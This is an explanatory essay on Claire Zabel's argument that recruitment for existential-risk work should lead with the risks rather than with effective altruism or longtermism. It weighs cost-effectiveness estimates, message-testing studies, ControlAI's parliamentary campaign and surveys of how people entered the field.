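# Claire Zabel's "EA and Longtermism: not a crux for saving the world"

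## What the post argues and where it came from

Claire Zabel's "EA and Longtermism: not a crux for saving the world" is an essay about how to recruit people to work on risks that could end or cripple human civilisation. It appeared on 2 June 2023 on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Zabel argued that recruiters should talk more about the dangers themselves and less about effective altruism and longtermism, the philosophies that had led many of them to this work.

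Zabel funded such recruitment as a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to her Coefficient Giving staff profile, she ran its capacity building team from 2018 to 2024. Open Philanthropy described the team's purpose as helping to "grow and support the pool of people" well placed to work on longtermist projects. Zabel wrote the essay in July 2022 as a memo for a retreat and often referred to it afterwards. She published it eleven months later with light edits and a few updates in square brackets, and by then she held most of its conclusions more strongly. She called it a hypothesis drawn partly from her own experience, and "not an official Open Phil position".

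### The terms

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of principles for using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Its followers share this method more than any particular cause. The principles in *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website, are sensitivity to scale, impartiality between people near and far, willingness to change one's mind, and attention to trade-offs. Its examples include malaria nets, caged hens, and the control of advanced AI.

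Longtermism is a narrower moral view. In a 2021 addition to *'Longtermism'* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill informally defined it as the view that changing the far future for the better is "a key moral priority of our time". He reserves "strong longtermism" for the view that this is *the* key priority. Much of longtermism's appeal comes from the fact that most of the people who will ever live may live in the future.

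An existential risk (x-risk) is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) uses a definition of this kind, following the philosopher Toby Ord. The US statute on govinfo defines the term more narrowly, as a risk of human extinction only. A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of severe harm on a global scale, including disasters from which humanity would recover. Definitions differ on how severe the harm must be. Open Philanthropy wrote of risks that "could endanger billions of people", while *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets the threshold at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and includes existential risk as a subset. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe by either standard, but it would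 be an existential one on Ord's definition only if civilisation never recovered.

The word "crux" comes from the rationality community, which overlaps with effective altruism and is interested in clear reasoning and, often, in AI. A crux is a belief you couldn't change your mind about without also changing your conclusion. Suppose a woman is moving to Lisbon for a job and also likes the sun. If she would move there even if Lisbon were rainy, the sun is a reason for her move but not a crux.

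### From effective altruism to existential risk

Zabel began by describing how many people who, like her, put existential risk first had come to do so. They were "EA-first": they cared about other people in general, liked rigorous research and reasoning about scale and expected value (the worth of each outcome weighted by its probability), and wanted to meet others with the same tastes. Then they came across philosophical and empirical arguments about the far future and the technologies that might shape it. Some became longtermists. They would have tried to improve the far future whether or not they thought they lived at an exceptional moment, and reducing existential risk was one of the main ways to do it. For most of the following decade, people who had started out EA-first led with EA ideas when they talked to outsiders, and Zabel granted that this had worked "pretty well".

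By 2022 she no longer thought that her priorities depended on that history. She wanted to help humanity through the arrival of transformative technologies, above all transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution did. She wrote that neither EA nor longtermism was a crux for this "anymore", and accepted that both were more likely to have been cruxes when existential risks seemed remote or improbable. People would make a small chance of disaster long after their deaths a top priority only if they gave great weight to people not yet alive, but concern for themselves and their children could be enough if the disaster may come within a couple of decades. Her claim about cruxes therefore depends on a forecast as well as on ethics. The AI researcher Neel Nanda and the blogger Scott Alexander had already made a similar case in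 posts from 2022, to which Zabel added an interest in people whose motives had little to do with any form of EA.

Zabel thought the existing pitch was failing to reach such people. She summed up the EA frame as using reasoning, mathematics and evidence to help sentient beings have better experiences, while being open to finding that most of these are beings one feels no attachment to. A softer version was trying to do good "in a kind of quantitative, cosmopolitan way". The longtermist frame requires caring that the vast majority of sentient beings probably live very far away in time and space and differ greatly from anyone one knows, and looking for ways to help them. Some people find all this too utilitarian or too philosophical, perhaps without realizing it. For others it clashes with their tastes or the way they want to live. Most people prefer to work on things close to them, and "longtermism"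 suggests sustainability and distant concerns, which makes it an odd label for anyone who fears a catastrophe soon.

An "x-risk first" frame starts with the danger. If existential risks are plausible and near, then "you and your loved ones might literally die", and the things you have worked for might be lost too, because a small group of people are doing very reckless things with technology. Trying to prevent this is good and noble. Zabel considered this message true, more intuitive, closer to the actual work and closer to common-sense morality, since many popular stories are about saving the world. Newcomers no longer have to accept an unusual moral view, but they do have to accept an unusual forecast and a contestable claim about who is to blame for the danger.

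Zabel had little evidence that the older frames were losing good people, and she acknowledged this, writing only that she "sometimes" saw "hints" of it. She was thinking of people who might nod along to the ideas and then go off to do something they found more exciting, rather than committed opponents of EA.

### The clean slate and the reversal test

To make her readers less attached to the usual approach, Zabel asked them to imagine waking up without their memories and then hearing the arguments that an existential catastrophe might be close. She doubted they would conclude from scratch that the best way to enlist others was to introduce them to EA and longtermist philosophy first. That plan would seem overcomplicated, since several steps would all have to succeed and the early ones would demand things of people that the final one does not. The natural plan would be to persuade people that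 the risks are large and imminent, without trying to change their moral philosophy.

Zabel called this the reversal test, but it is looser than the original test of that name. Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed the original in *The Reversal Test*, which discusses whether it would be good to raise human intelligence by genetic engineering or other means. The test is meant to detect status quo bias, the irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. If someone thinks that changing a parameter in one direction would have bad consequences overall, and that changing it in the opposite direction would too, they have to explain why the present value cannot be improved on. If they have no explanation, there is reason to suspect bias. Bostrom and Ord reasoned that when a quantity can take a wide range of values, very few of those values are local optima (points from which a small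 step either way makes things worse), so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them.

Bostrom and Ord thought that some defenders of the status quo could meet the challenge. They could point to transition costs, as with the United States' reluctance to go metric, or to a risk of large losses for the sake of small gains. Bostrom and Ord also noted that the test is less conclusive for very large changes.

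Zabel's thought experiment has no quantity that could be raised or lowered. A stricter version could use the share of outreach money that goes to EA-first projects. One could ask anyone who objects to lowering that share whether it should rise, and anyone who says no to both would have to explain why the current share is about right. This would be fairer to defenders of the EA-first route, who could reply that groups and conferences take years to build and that running them down is expensive. Zabel's clean slate rules out that reply. It also removes some evidence, because people who have lost their memories don't know which recruits came from where, and Zabel herself thought this record was the best argument against her. Her experiment can make readers suspicious of a habit, but it doesn't show whether the habit came from inertia or experience.

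### Why the case had grown stronger

Zabel thought a direct approach would have been worth trying ten years earlier, but that the case for it would then have looked "a lot weaker". The biggest change since then, according to a bracketed note from 2023, was in AI. Compared with 2012, AI systems outperformed people in many more areas, progress was faster, and far more people knew about it. More respected people had also made the argument for concern about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, and had made it more persuasive. COVID-19 had made human-made biological threats easier to take seriously, and respected institutions' poor performance suggested that there weren't many capable experts to fall back on. She added that "maybe" Brexit, Trump's presidency, crackdowns in China and Russia's war on Ukraine had got people used to the idea of large and sudden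 dangers. These changes are evidence about how readily strangers will believe in the risks, not about what they do once they believe in them.

Several of Zabel's other reasons concern people who are introduced to EA first. It felt "a bit dicey" to her to introduce people to EA while hoping, and fairly confidently expecting, that they would end up in one particular place. Some newcomers hope for an accessible way to be a good person and feel let down when they find something elitist and far from its roots. A group that says it works on existential risk is less likely to disappoint people in that way.

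The causes also interfered with each other. Someone who wants to speak freely about whether insects are sentient has different needs from someone working on policy in the US government, who has to look respectable. Some people in global health and animal welfare felt that the x-risk side was damaging their reputations and crowding them out of shared spaces such as EA Global, the movement's conference series. Zabel also took a point from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, that members of a mixed group find it socially awkward to argue that their own cause matters far more than their colleagues' causes, even when they believe it.

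She also expected the EA-first route, which goes through moral philosophy, to seem stranger every year if transformative AI comes to seem very close and prominent people are sounding alarms. In a single bullet point, she argued that much of the value in global health and farm animal welfare comes from people with no interest in EA, so by default we should expect such people to be able to contribute a lot to reducing existential risk. This argument perhaps deserved more room. A sceptic could answer that global health was an established profession, with salaries and visible patients, long before EA existed, and that existential risk work in 2022 had little of the kind.

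Zabel also suspected that her readers overrated the frames through which they had been recruited. These frames were already established, and habits had formed around them. Readers remembered being persuaded by them and tended to assume that other people thought the same way. They also enjoyed the company of the people who joined through these frames, but Zabel wrote that the point was to win on these problems and "not hang out with the people we admire the most". Many had friends and employees who were more attached to EA than to existential risk, so moving away from EA would hurt them socially. Some owed their status to a talent for philosophy that would matter less under a plainer frame. These suspicions give readers reason to be less confident, but they don't establish which frame works better. Zabel's side could also wrongly assume that others think alike, since someone who works on AI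 risk every day may overestimate how many strangers will share their alarm.

### What Zabel proposed

Zabel's proposal was milder than her title suggests. She wanted many more experiments with recruitment that does not start from EA or longtermism, using a wide range of messages and styles, through organisations, local groups, courses, blogs, videos, books, retreats and one-to-one conversations. These could centre on existential risk, AI safety, or the "most important century" hypothesis, roughly the idea that new technology may make this century decisive for the whole of the future. She guessed that "a medium-sized reallocation" away from the EA-first route would be good to try for a few years, but gave no figure. She also suggested that readers try thinking without an EA or longtermist identity for a while, for their own clarity.

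Zabel was unsure about separate x-risk infrastructure. A forum is useful largely because everyone else is on it, so an "Existential Risk Forum" would compete with the EA Forum for the same readers, whereas another course or retreat would not.

Zabel listed the counterarguments she knew of but did not answer the most awkward one. A surprisingly large fraction of the people doing valuable x-risk work had come in through EA, more than she would have expected even given how heavily the movement had recruited that way, though many had also come through the rationality community. She knew of relatively few people working full-time on AI or biosecurity risks who had been drawn in by the x-risk frame alone, though her 2023 note says that this had seemed more true a year earlier. This evidence is hard to interpret because hardly anyone had tried recruiting with that frame alone at scale, but Zabel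 had already allowed for that when she called the fraction surprising.

She had answers to some of the other objections:

- Nobody yet knows which strategies are best, so patience and truth-seeking matter. Zabel thought it unlikely that views would shift so far that imminent transformative technology stopped being a plausible reason to focus on existential risk.
- EA has likable ideas and a track record with the global poor, which make existential risk seem less weird. She thought the gap in public image had closed a lot over the previous year and was maybe gone, and that trading on the good name of other causes could be unfair to the people working on them.
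- Existential risk is not a natural category either, and recruiters should go straight to AI safety or biosecurity. She favoured doing some of this, but still saw a use for a broader label when explaining background ideas, such as the difference between an existential and a global catastrophic risk.

Some people had also told her that they particularly wanted those working on transformative technology to have cosmopolitan, altruistic values. She did not reply to this directly, but returned to it while rejecting three views that readers might attribute to her. She did not think that EA recruitment for its own sake should stop. She expected it to keep appealing to "lots of great people" and wanted to keep it strong. She did not think the terms "EA" and "longtermism" were useless, only that people moderately over-extended them. She also did not think it implausible that the goals of existential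 risk reduction and EA would diverge. For instance, the wellbeing of digital minds might come to look more important from an EA perspective than preventing misaligned AI, and the two aims might conflict. A colleague who cared only about existential risk would then be less helpful, from that perspective, than one who shared EA values. Zabel considered this a real drawback, but judged that the case for more x-risk outreach outweighed it.

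### From a crux to a recruiting strategy

The post's title means that Zabel, and others in her position, would still put existential risks first if they gave up EA and longtermism. Zabel recommends that outreach lead with those risks more often. That recommendation is about recruitment, and it doesn't follow from the claim about priorities. A marine biologist may have chosen her career because of a film about dolphins she saw when she was nine. She may now find the film silly and be committed to her work regardless, but that wouldn't show that such films recruit nobody. Similarly, people already working on existential risk might no longer need EA as a reason to do so, even if EA first got them to listen and gave them friends who took the subject seriously.

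Whether something is a crux also depends on the person and the conclusion. Zabel was describing her own views after years of working among effective altruists, and she still sounds like one when she states her priority. She wants to make the future better "for sentient beings" and thinks this is likely the most important thing anyone can do. The x-risk-first message concludes only that a looming catastrophe is very bad and that it is good to try to stop it. Someone could accept this and still decide that their career would be better spent on another problem. A participant in the discussion *Should we spend a lot of time talking about longtermist philosophy?* relayed a similar distinction, that longtermism is clearly not a crux for supporting work on global catastrophic risks but is clearly important for how a funder like Open Philanthropy sets its relative priorities.

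The claim about priorities supports the recommendation in one respect. If it is true, a recruiter can make the direct appeal in good faith, and a listener who accepts the facts needs no further philosophical premise. Otherwise, the appeal leaves out a premise that its conclusion depends on.

The recommendation's other assumptions are empirical claims about people. The direct appeal has to persuade some people whom the EA-first route misses. Enough of them have to change careers and stay with the work after their initial alarm fades. They have to judge well which projects reduce the risk, and notice if the priorities should change. The gains also have to exceed whatever the EA-first route loses when money and attention move elsewhere. Zabel gave reasons to expect some of this but very little evidence for any of it, so it was sensible for her to ask for experiments.

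## Whether reducing catastrophic risk is a priority without longtermism

Zabel built on two posts from 2022. In February, Neel Nanda (2022), in *Post 45: Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, argued that two claims justify most of what EA asks people to do: AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%. Nanda, who worked full-time on AI safety, gave people alive today priority over those in the distant future and did not really identify as a longtermist, but he saw "basically no important implications" of this for his actions. He called the two claims "really weird" and thought newcomers were right to doubt them, so he wanted recruiters to focus on defending them and discuss moral philosophy later.

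Two months later, Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. On those numbers AI might kill "you and everyone you know", so he saw no need to begin with people living in the year 30,000. Alexander thought that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists would rarely disagree in practice. To make them disagree, he had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain, which he noted nobody is ever offered, and a 1% chance of preventing a war that kills all ten billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to a short-termist, while a longtermist also counts everyone who would never be born because of the war.

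A large risk is a priority only if people can reduce it at a reasonable cost. Nanda did not estimate that cost. Alexander calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse was worth about 7,000 lives, which the best global health charities could save for $30 million. He guessed that spending $30 million on reducing the risk would "probably do much better" than a one-in-a-million chance.

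### What a government should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2024) estimated the costs and benefits for the US government. The researcher Jaime Sevilla had already cited their argument in a 2023 comment on Zabel's post, as a reason to also drop the term "existential risk" and talk about global catastrophic risk instead.

Shulman and Thornley count only events that kill at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to derive a risk of at least 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. An American alive today would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such an event within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They propose a ten-year programme of vaccines, pathogen monitoring, nuclear safeguards and AI safety research. It would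 cost less than $400 billion, and they assume it would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

That reduction saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies price such benefits using the "value of a statistical life", which they infer from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years would go to Americans already alive, so the programme is worth its cost even if we give no weight to future people.

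Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 points is a judgement. They ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and suggest that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them, though they consider 0.5 points a better estimate. Their case for pandemic measures needs less guesswork. They calculate that the measures would pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of another COVID-19 from 1% to 0.8%.

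They also argue that longtermism "overshoots" as a basis for policy. If losing future generations is an overwhelming moral loss, governments should impose extreme burdens on the living for tiny reductions in existential risk, and voters would not accept that.

However, a government's test is much easier to pass than an altruist's. If a $400 billion programme reduces the risk of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points, it costs $80,000 for each life saved on average. If it reduces the risk by 0.5 points, it costs $16,000. Both figures are far below the $7 million an agency will pay to save a life. But GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated in 2022 that its top global health charities could save a life for about $4,500.

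### The price of a life

If spending $10 billion lowers the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point, it saves 80 million of the 8 billion people alive today in expectation, at $125 per life. If the same reduction costs $100 billion, each life costs $1,250. Even counting only people alive today, reducing existential risk costs less per life than GiveWell's $4,500 as long as each percentage point costs less than $360 billion.

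The two prices match those in a proposal by Linch, a forum user, for a fund that would cut existential risk by 0.01 percentage points for every $100 million to $1 billion spent. Eli Lifland's *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022) lists them alongside other estimates, several of which are derived from work by the careers charity 80,000 Hours or from Ord's probabilities.

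| Work | Cost per life saved | Starting point | What Lifland assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk in general | $125–$1,250 | Linch's proposed fund | The catastrophe kills all 8 billion people |
| AI risk | $375 | 80,000 Hours: an extra $100 million a year cuts the risk by 1% | 30 years of spending, and a 1% cut in Ord's 10% risk |
| Animal welfare | $450 (human-life equivalent) | A post rating it about ten times as effective as global health | The post's weighing of animals against humans |
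| Biological existential risk | $1,000 | A paper on biosecurity: $250 billion cuts the risk by 1% | Ord's 3% risk, which gives $104,167, then about a hundredfold reduction |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 | 80,000 Hours: a 10–85% chance of war in a century | A 40% chance, 5 billion deaths, and $25 billion to cut the risk by 1% |
| Global health | $4,500 | GiveWell | No adjustment |

Existential risk work is estimated to be about 4 to 36 times as cost-effective as global health work, but Lifland called the two roughly equal because the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. He concluded that strongly prioritizing existential risk may require caring about future people.

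Lifland's caution was justified. He reduced the cost estimate for biological risk a hundredfold because the paper called its estimate conservative and because the work would also prevent smaller pandemics. Without that reduction, biosecurity costs 23 times as much per life saved as global health. His adjustments are also inconsistent. He meant to treat nuclear war as being as tractable as biological risk, but his figure of $1,000 per life for biological risk implies about $2.4 billion for each 1% reduction in risk, and he used $25 billion for nuclear war. With the lower number, preventing nuclear war would cost about $120 per life saved.

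A commenter pointed out that the $125–$1,250 range was a proposal for what funders should be willing to pay, which doesn't show that anyone can buy risk reduction at that price. Linch replied that the comparison was not clearly wrong, but that much of the range came from "an afternoon of relatively clear thinking". Linch also suggested a moderate penalty because some of the projects under consideration would help civilisation recover from a disaster without saving most people from it.

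Other commenters gave reasons to lower or raise the estimate. Returns to spending diminish, and one commenter guessed that money added after the first few decades would achieve 10 to 100 times less than the first billion dollars. Most people alive today will die within a century anyway, so a catastrophe late in the century would do them little harm. A reason to raise the estimate is that work against extreme pandemics also helps with ordinary ones, as vaccine research did with COVID-19. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, thought an advantage of 4 to 20 times was not a "slam dunk".

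The argument resumed in 2025, when a forum user called cb responded to a new collection of academic essays on longtermism with a post titled *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*. Thornley replied that concern for future people *is* a crux. The more optimistic of his calculations with Shulman put the cost of saving a present person by reducing catastrophic risk at about $9,000, and malaria prevention could save two people for that. Another commenter called this clearly wrong, arguing that an AI safety effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, costing $26 billion in today's money, would save lives at $325 each if it removed even one percentage point of risk.

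The two sides agree on the number of people at risk but disagree about how much it would cost to reduce the risk by one percentage point. Shulman and Thornley's better estimate implies a cost of around $800 billion, about thirty times the other commenter's figure. Thornley conceded that such calculations have to be "a little vibes-based", because there is little evidence about how much any project reduces risk.

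### Whose priority it is

An impartial altruist who gives no weight to future people therefore has no clear reason to prioritize reducing existential risk. Considering farm animals weakens the case further. One of Lifland's commenters thought that, if future people don't count, work against factory farming was plausibly 10 to 1,000 times more cost-effective than reducing existential risk.

Most people give future people some weight. In reply to Thornley, cb noted that people more commonly count them for somewhat less than present people, and expected work on existential risk to look good under a small discount. One of Lifland's commenters guessed that existential risk becomes the top priority if future generations together matter at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present one, which is far less weight than strong longtermism gives them. Alexander also told Lifland that he relied on an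 intuition that extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". Altruists like these may not need longtermism to prioritize existential risk, but they probably need some concern for the future.

The cost of saving a stranger hardly matters to people who care mostly about those close to them. Vanessa Kosoy, who has made reducing AI risk her life's mission, commented on Zabel's post that she was not a longtermist and perhaps not an effective altruist either. She values herself and the people around her far more than strangers, and wants to prevent AI catastrophe because otherwise "we are all going to die".

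Fear of death, for oneself and one's loved ones, is a good reason to want the problem solved, but a weaker reason to work on it oneself. If one career lowers the risk by one in a million, it saves an expected 8,000 lives among 8 billion people, but only about a hundred-thousandth of a life among the worker and ten loved ones. Lifland similarly wrote that someone who cared only about their family would probably do better to enjoy the time they had. Kosoy can answer this because she is also committed to cooperating with others and favours norms that reward people for improving the world, but her position depends on that commitment as well as the fear of death.

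Longtermists have the most obvious reason to prioritize preventing extinction, though there is some dispute even about this. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) use standard models of population change to challenge the view that anyone who weighs present and future generations equally must make reducing existential risk their top priority.

### From 99% to 100%

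A disaster that killed 99% of 8 billion people would leave 7.92 billion dead. Killing everyone would add 80 million deaths, about 1% more. Kosoy considers the two outcomes about equally bad, and she would say the same if the smaller disaster killed 99.99%. Tom Barnes (2023) pointed out in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* that many longtermists see a huge difference between the two outcomes, because the survivors of the smaller disaster could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time.

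Forum user Arepo objected that the appeal in Zabel's post blurs this difference. Fear that you and your loved ones might die is a reason to prevent nuclear war, great-power conflict and any pandemic that kills 90% of people. Someone who joins for that reason may find that their new colleagues work on AI and, occasionally, on pandemics that could kill everyone. Arepo wanted recruiters either to take the lesser catastrophes more seriously or to be open about which causes they put first.

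The objection is strongest for pandemics and nuclear war. With AI, as Linch observed, either nearly everyone dies or nearly no one does, so the personal and longtermist arguments support much the same work. The two arguments differ on refuges, for example. Shulman and Thornley say that shelters designed to help civilisation recover do little for people alive today but a lot for the long-run future.

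How much the survival of the last 1% of people matters to a longtermist depends on the chance that civilisation recovers. If it has a 90% chance of recovering after losing 99% of its people, that disaster is about a tenth as bad for the far future as extinction, but it would still be the bigger problem if it were more than ten times as likely. Replying to Barnes, the user titotal thought such disasters might be many orders of magnitude likelier than extinction, since a virus that deadly would probably burn out before it reached every bunker and remote village. Pablo answered that a few thousand survivors would stay vulnerable for a long time and might never recover, in which case the virus would have caused an existential catastrophe without killing everyone. If Pablo is right, longtermists have more reason to worry about the catastrophes that Arepo accused them of neglecting. Even cb, in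 *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, accepted that longtermism matters when ranking these catastrophes against extinction.

### Work that prevents no catastrophe

Barnes also worried about longtermist projects unrelated to catastrophes, such as reforming institutions or saving money to give away later. He wrote that preventing extinction might take humanity from none of its potential to 1% of it, and that going from 1% to 100% would gain 99 times as much. If the future will contain more suffering than happiness, preventing extinction might do harm. cb agreed that work on improving the far future, as opposed to making sure there is one, probably needs longtermism.

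Michael Townsend, a researcher at the donor organisation Giving What We Can, replied that its new "global catastrophic risks" (GCR) category was meant for donors with various motives and could include recommendations that only a longtermist would accept. Stephen Clare suggested talking about care for future generations, which separates recoverable disasters from permanent ones. Arepo thought that longtermists had already neglected this kind of work while concentrating on extinction, so the new label could hardly have caused this. Zabel agreed that some of these drawbacks deserved a lot of weight, but said that shorter AI timelines had made her favour "GCR" over "longtermism" more strongly.

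Barnes had guessed that reducing catastrophic risk was probably no better for present generations than helping people and animals directly. Ian David Moss replied that in rough calculations by his organisation, the Effective Institutions Project, it was hard to find a better option than reducing risk, even over ten years, though the calculations left out animals. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought reducing risk would be much better than direct help, because advanced technology might improve the lives of people now alive more than a thousandfold.

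Greenblatt added that on a narrow version of this view, speeding up AI might do more good than making it safer. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the population. Someone who counts only present lives, and expects safe AI to end most of those deaths, could accept up to about 0.75 percentage points of extra extinction risk to get it a year earlier, but a longtermist would refuse. MacAskill had warned in his reply to Alexander that non-longtermists who learn how important AI is may decide to speed it up. He doubted that longtermists and others agreed on what to do even in 2022, and thought that any such agreement was "a very fragile state of affairs".

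## Whether a direct appeal recruits the right people

MacAskill doubted that anyone could find the best recruiting message by thinking hard about it. In his 2022 reply to Alexander, he wrote that people who know a set of ideas well can hardly imagine hearing them for the first time. He also thought that Ezra Klein's and Tyler Cowen's podcast listeners respond to very different messages, although the two audiences are much alike. He wanted to promote both existential risk and longtermism, see how well each caught on, and improve the versions that did. He leaned towards longtermism because it was closer to what he fundamentally believed.

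One respondent objected, much as Zabel did, that teaching longtermism first adds a step, but granted that longtermism might still be a good gateway because people who care about it start spending time with effective altruists and hear about AI from them. If so, the EA-first route works partly by introducing people to a community, which a group devoted to AI safety could also do.

### Which messages people like

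MacAskill cited tests by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, in which educated members of the public reacted about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. The tests included no message specifically about AI risk. David Moss of Rethink Priorities told Barnes in November 2023 that he knew of no study directly comparing the competing labels, and that his team's tests for other organisations often had surprising results.

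Rethink Priorities has since compared them, with part of the funding coming from Open Philanthropy. About 1,200 British adults read the names and short descriptions of several ideas and causes and rated how much they liked each on a seven-point scale. AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. Effective altruism scored about the same as effective giving. Longtermism was also the least popular idea among about 2,100 Americans, whether they saw the word, a description or both.

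Users of a prediction market wrongly expected the British to prefer effective altruism to catastrophic risk reduction, and effective giving to AI safety. This supports MacAskill's warning about armchair judgement, as does a later test of slogans for the EA website, reported in *Framing EA* (Moss, 2025). In that test, "doing good better", the title of MacAskill's first book, made people less interested in EA than phrases about doing "the most good" did.

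These results are a good reason not to open with longtermism. They are weaker evidence for Zabel's own message, because the participants read about a field that "seeks to reduce risks" and nobody told them they and their loved ones might die. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested more alarming themes on 1,063 people. Existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to people pushing away reminders of their own death and struggling to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

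However, both teams were studying how to mobilise the public, and a recruiter needs far fewer people. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people already working on AI safety are unusual in being able to hear such a message and act on it. A message that puts off nine people in ten could still be the best way to find the tenth. Neither team tested its messages specifically on the students and professionals Zabel hoped to reach.

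David Nash, commenting on Zabel's post, thought recruiters should be even more specific, because he expected more people to be interested in AI safety or biosecurity than in existential risk, especially senior people with careers in those fields. The British public liked AI safety, pandemic preparedness and catastrophic risk reduction about equally, so Nash's claim doesn't seem to hold for people in general, but it may hold for professionals. One commenter on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* had met someone who already wanted to work on AI safety and did a fellowship in it, but didn't realise from the EA label that EA Global covered the subject.

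Nash's professionals are also the people AI safety experts say the field lacks. In 2023 Justen, Base and Li sent a survey to 54 of these experts. Nineteen replied, and they most wanted more information security specialists, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students. An information security specialist can probably see why AI companies need protection from thieves without hearing about EA or existential risk.

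### Whether agreement turns into work

Nick Laing, another commenter, expected people to agree with a direct appeal and perhaps give it "instagram likes", but thought very few would devote their lives to the cause. He argued that enduring movements, such as the civil rights movement, religions and socialism, have a well-developed philosophy behind them, as EA does. He suggested that someone test the direct approach by starting a group against existential risk without drawing on the EA crowd, and said he would love to be proved wrong.

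Laing's examples are all movements that lasted, so they don't show how many movements with a rich philosophy failed. Many people also spend their lives in demanding jobs without such a philosophy. Fire brigades, for example, keep their staff for decades with pay, training and comradeship.

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has tried something close to Laing's test on British lawmakers. Its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez and her colleagues started with no contacts in Parliament. They wrote to members, followed up relentlessly, and asked those they met to support a statement that mentions the risk of extinction from AI. García Martínez (2025) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three of the lawmakers they met agreed.

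The staffers and MPs who first saw the statement predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that more than 100 lawmakers had signed it by February 2026. The first ten were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues and the campaign grew faster.

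García Martínez starts by handing over the 2023 statement on extinction risk and pointing to the signatures of the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies. She explains why they are worried only after that, because a stranger who opens by asserting the danger herself has to prove it. Her success supports Zabel's view that respected people's warnings had made a direct appeal easier, but a recruiter without such a list of names may do worse.

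By May 2026 ControlAI's campaign had 125 supporters, and nearly half of the previously uncommitted lawmakers it met had signed. lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, ranks it at or near the top of nine British campaigns for speed. lgonza and a co-author declare a conflict of interest, because they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. The ranking also depends on which supporters are counted. About 46 were MPs, or roughly 35 a year, while the People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months. The People's Pledge, however, had public opinion and much of the press behind it.

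Beyond signing, some of ControlAI's supporters spoke in two House of Lords debates, and in March 2026 one supporter, the MP Alex Sobel, drafted an amendment that would let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI also says its work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

The general public has done less. ControlAI has more than 200,000 people on its mailing list, about a quarter of them in the UK. The British subscribers have sent a little over 10,000 emails, so at most about a fifth of them have written. lgonza estimates that these emails alone brought in five to ten lawmakers. That is useful, but it looks more like the shallow support that Laing predicted.

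The campaign shows that talk of extinction doesn't necessarily drive respectable people away. But Laing's prediction was about people who would spend their careers on the problem. The campaign doesn't settle whether he was right, because lawmakers can sign a statement quickly without changing jobs. The best evidence on that question comes from career histories.

### How people entered the field

Between September and November 2020, Zabel and her colleague Eli Rose surveyed people who were doing or considering longtermist work and whose careers the two of them or their advisers thought especially valuable. Open Philanthropy offered each person $200 to answer questions that probably took about three hours, and 217 of the 242 people invited responded. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* lists 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), EA groups, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer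 Yudkowsky and Peter Singer among the influences that had helped respondents most. Of the credit respondents gave to groups, 65–75% went to university groups, including 40–55% to those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard.

The way Open Philanthropy chose its sample makes it hard to tell how strongly this supports the EA-first route. It looked for people who knew "EA/EA-adjacent" ideas, the surveyors, or someone else in the community well enough not to find the questions strange. Someone who had reached AI safety without encountering EA or adjacent ideas was therefore unlikely to be invited. The surveyors also counted work on global catastrophic risks as "EA-adjacent", so someone who began with Singer's essays on poverty and someone who began with an AI reading group could both count as having entered through "EA/EA-adjacent" ideas. Rose also acknowledged that the answers came mainly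 from success stories and provided little information about people who had turned away.

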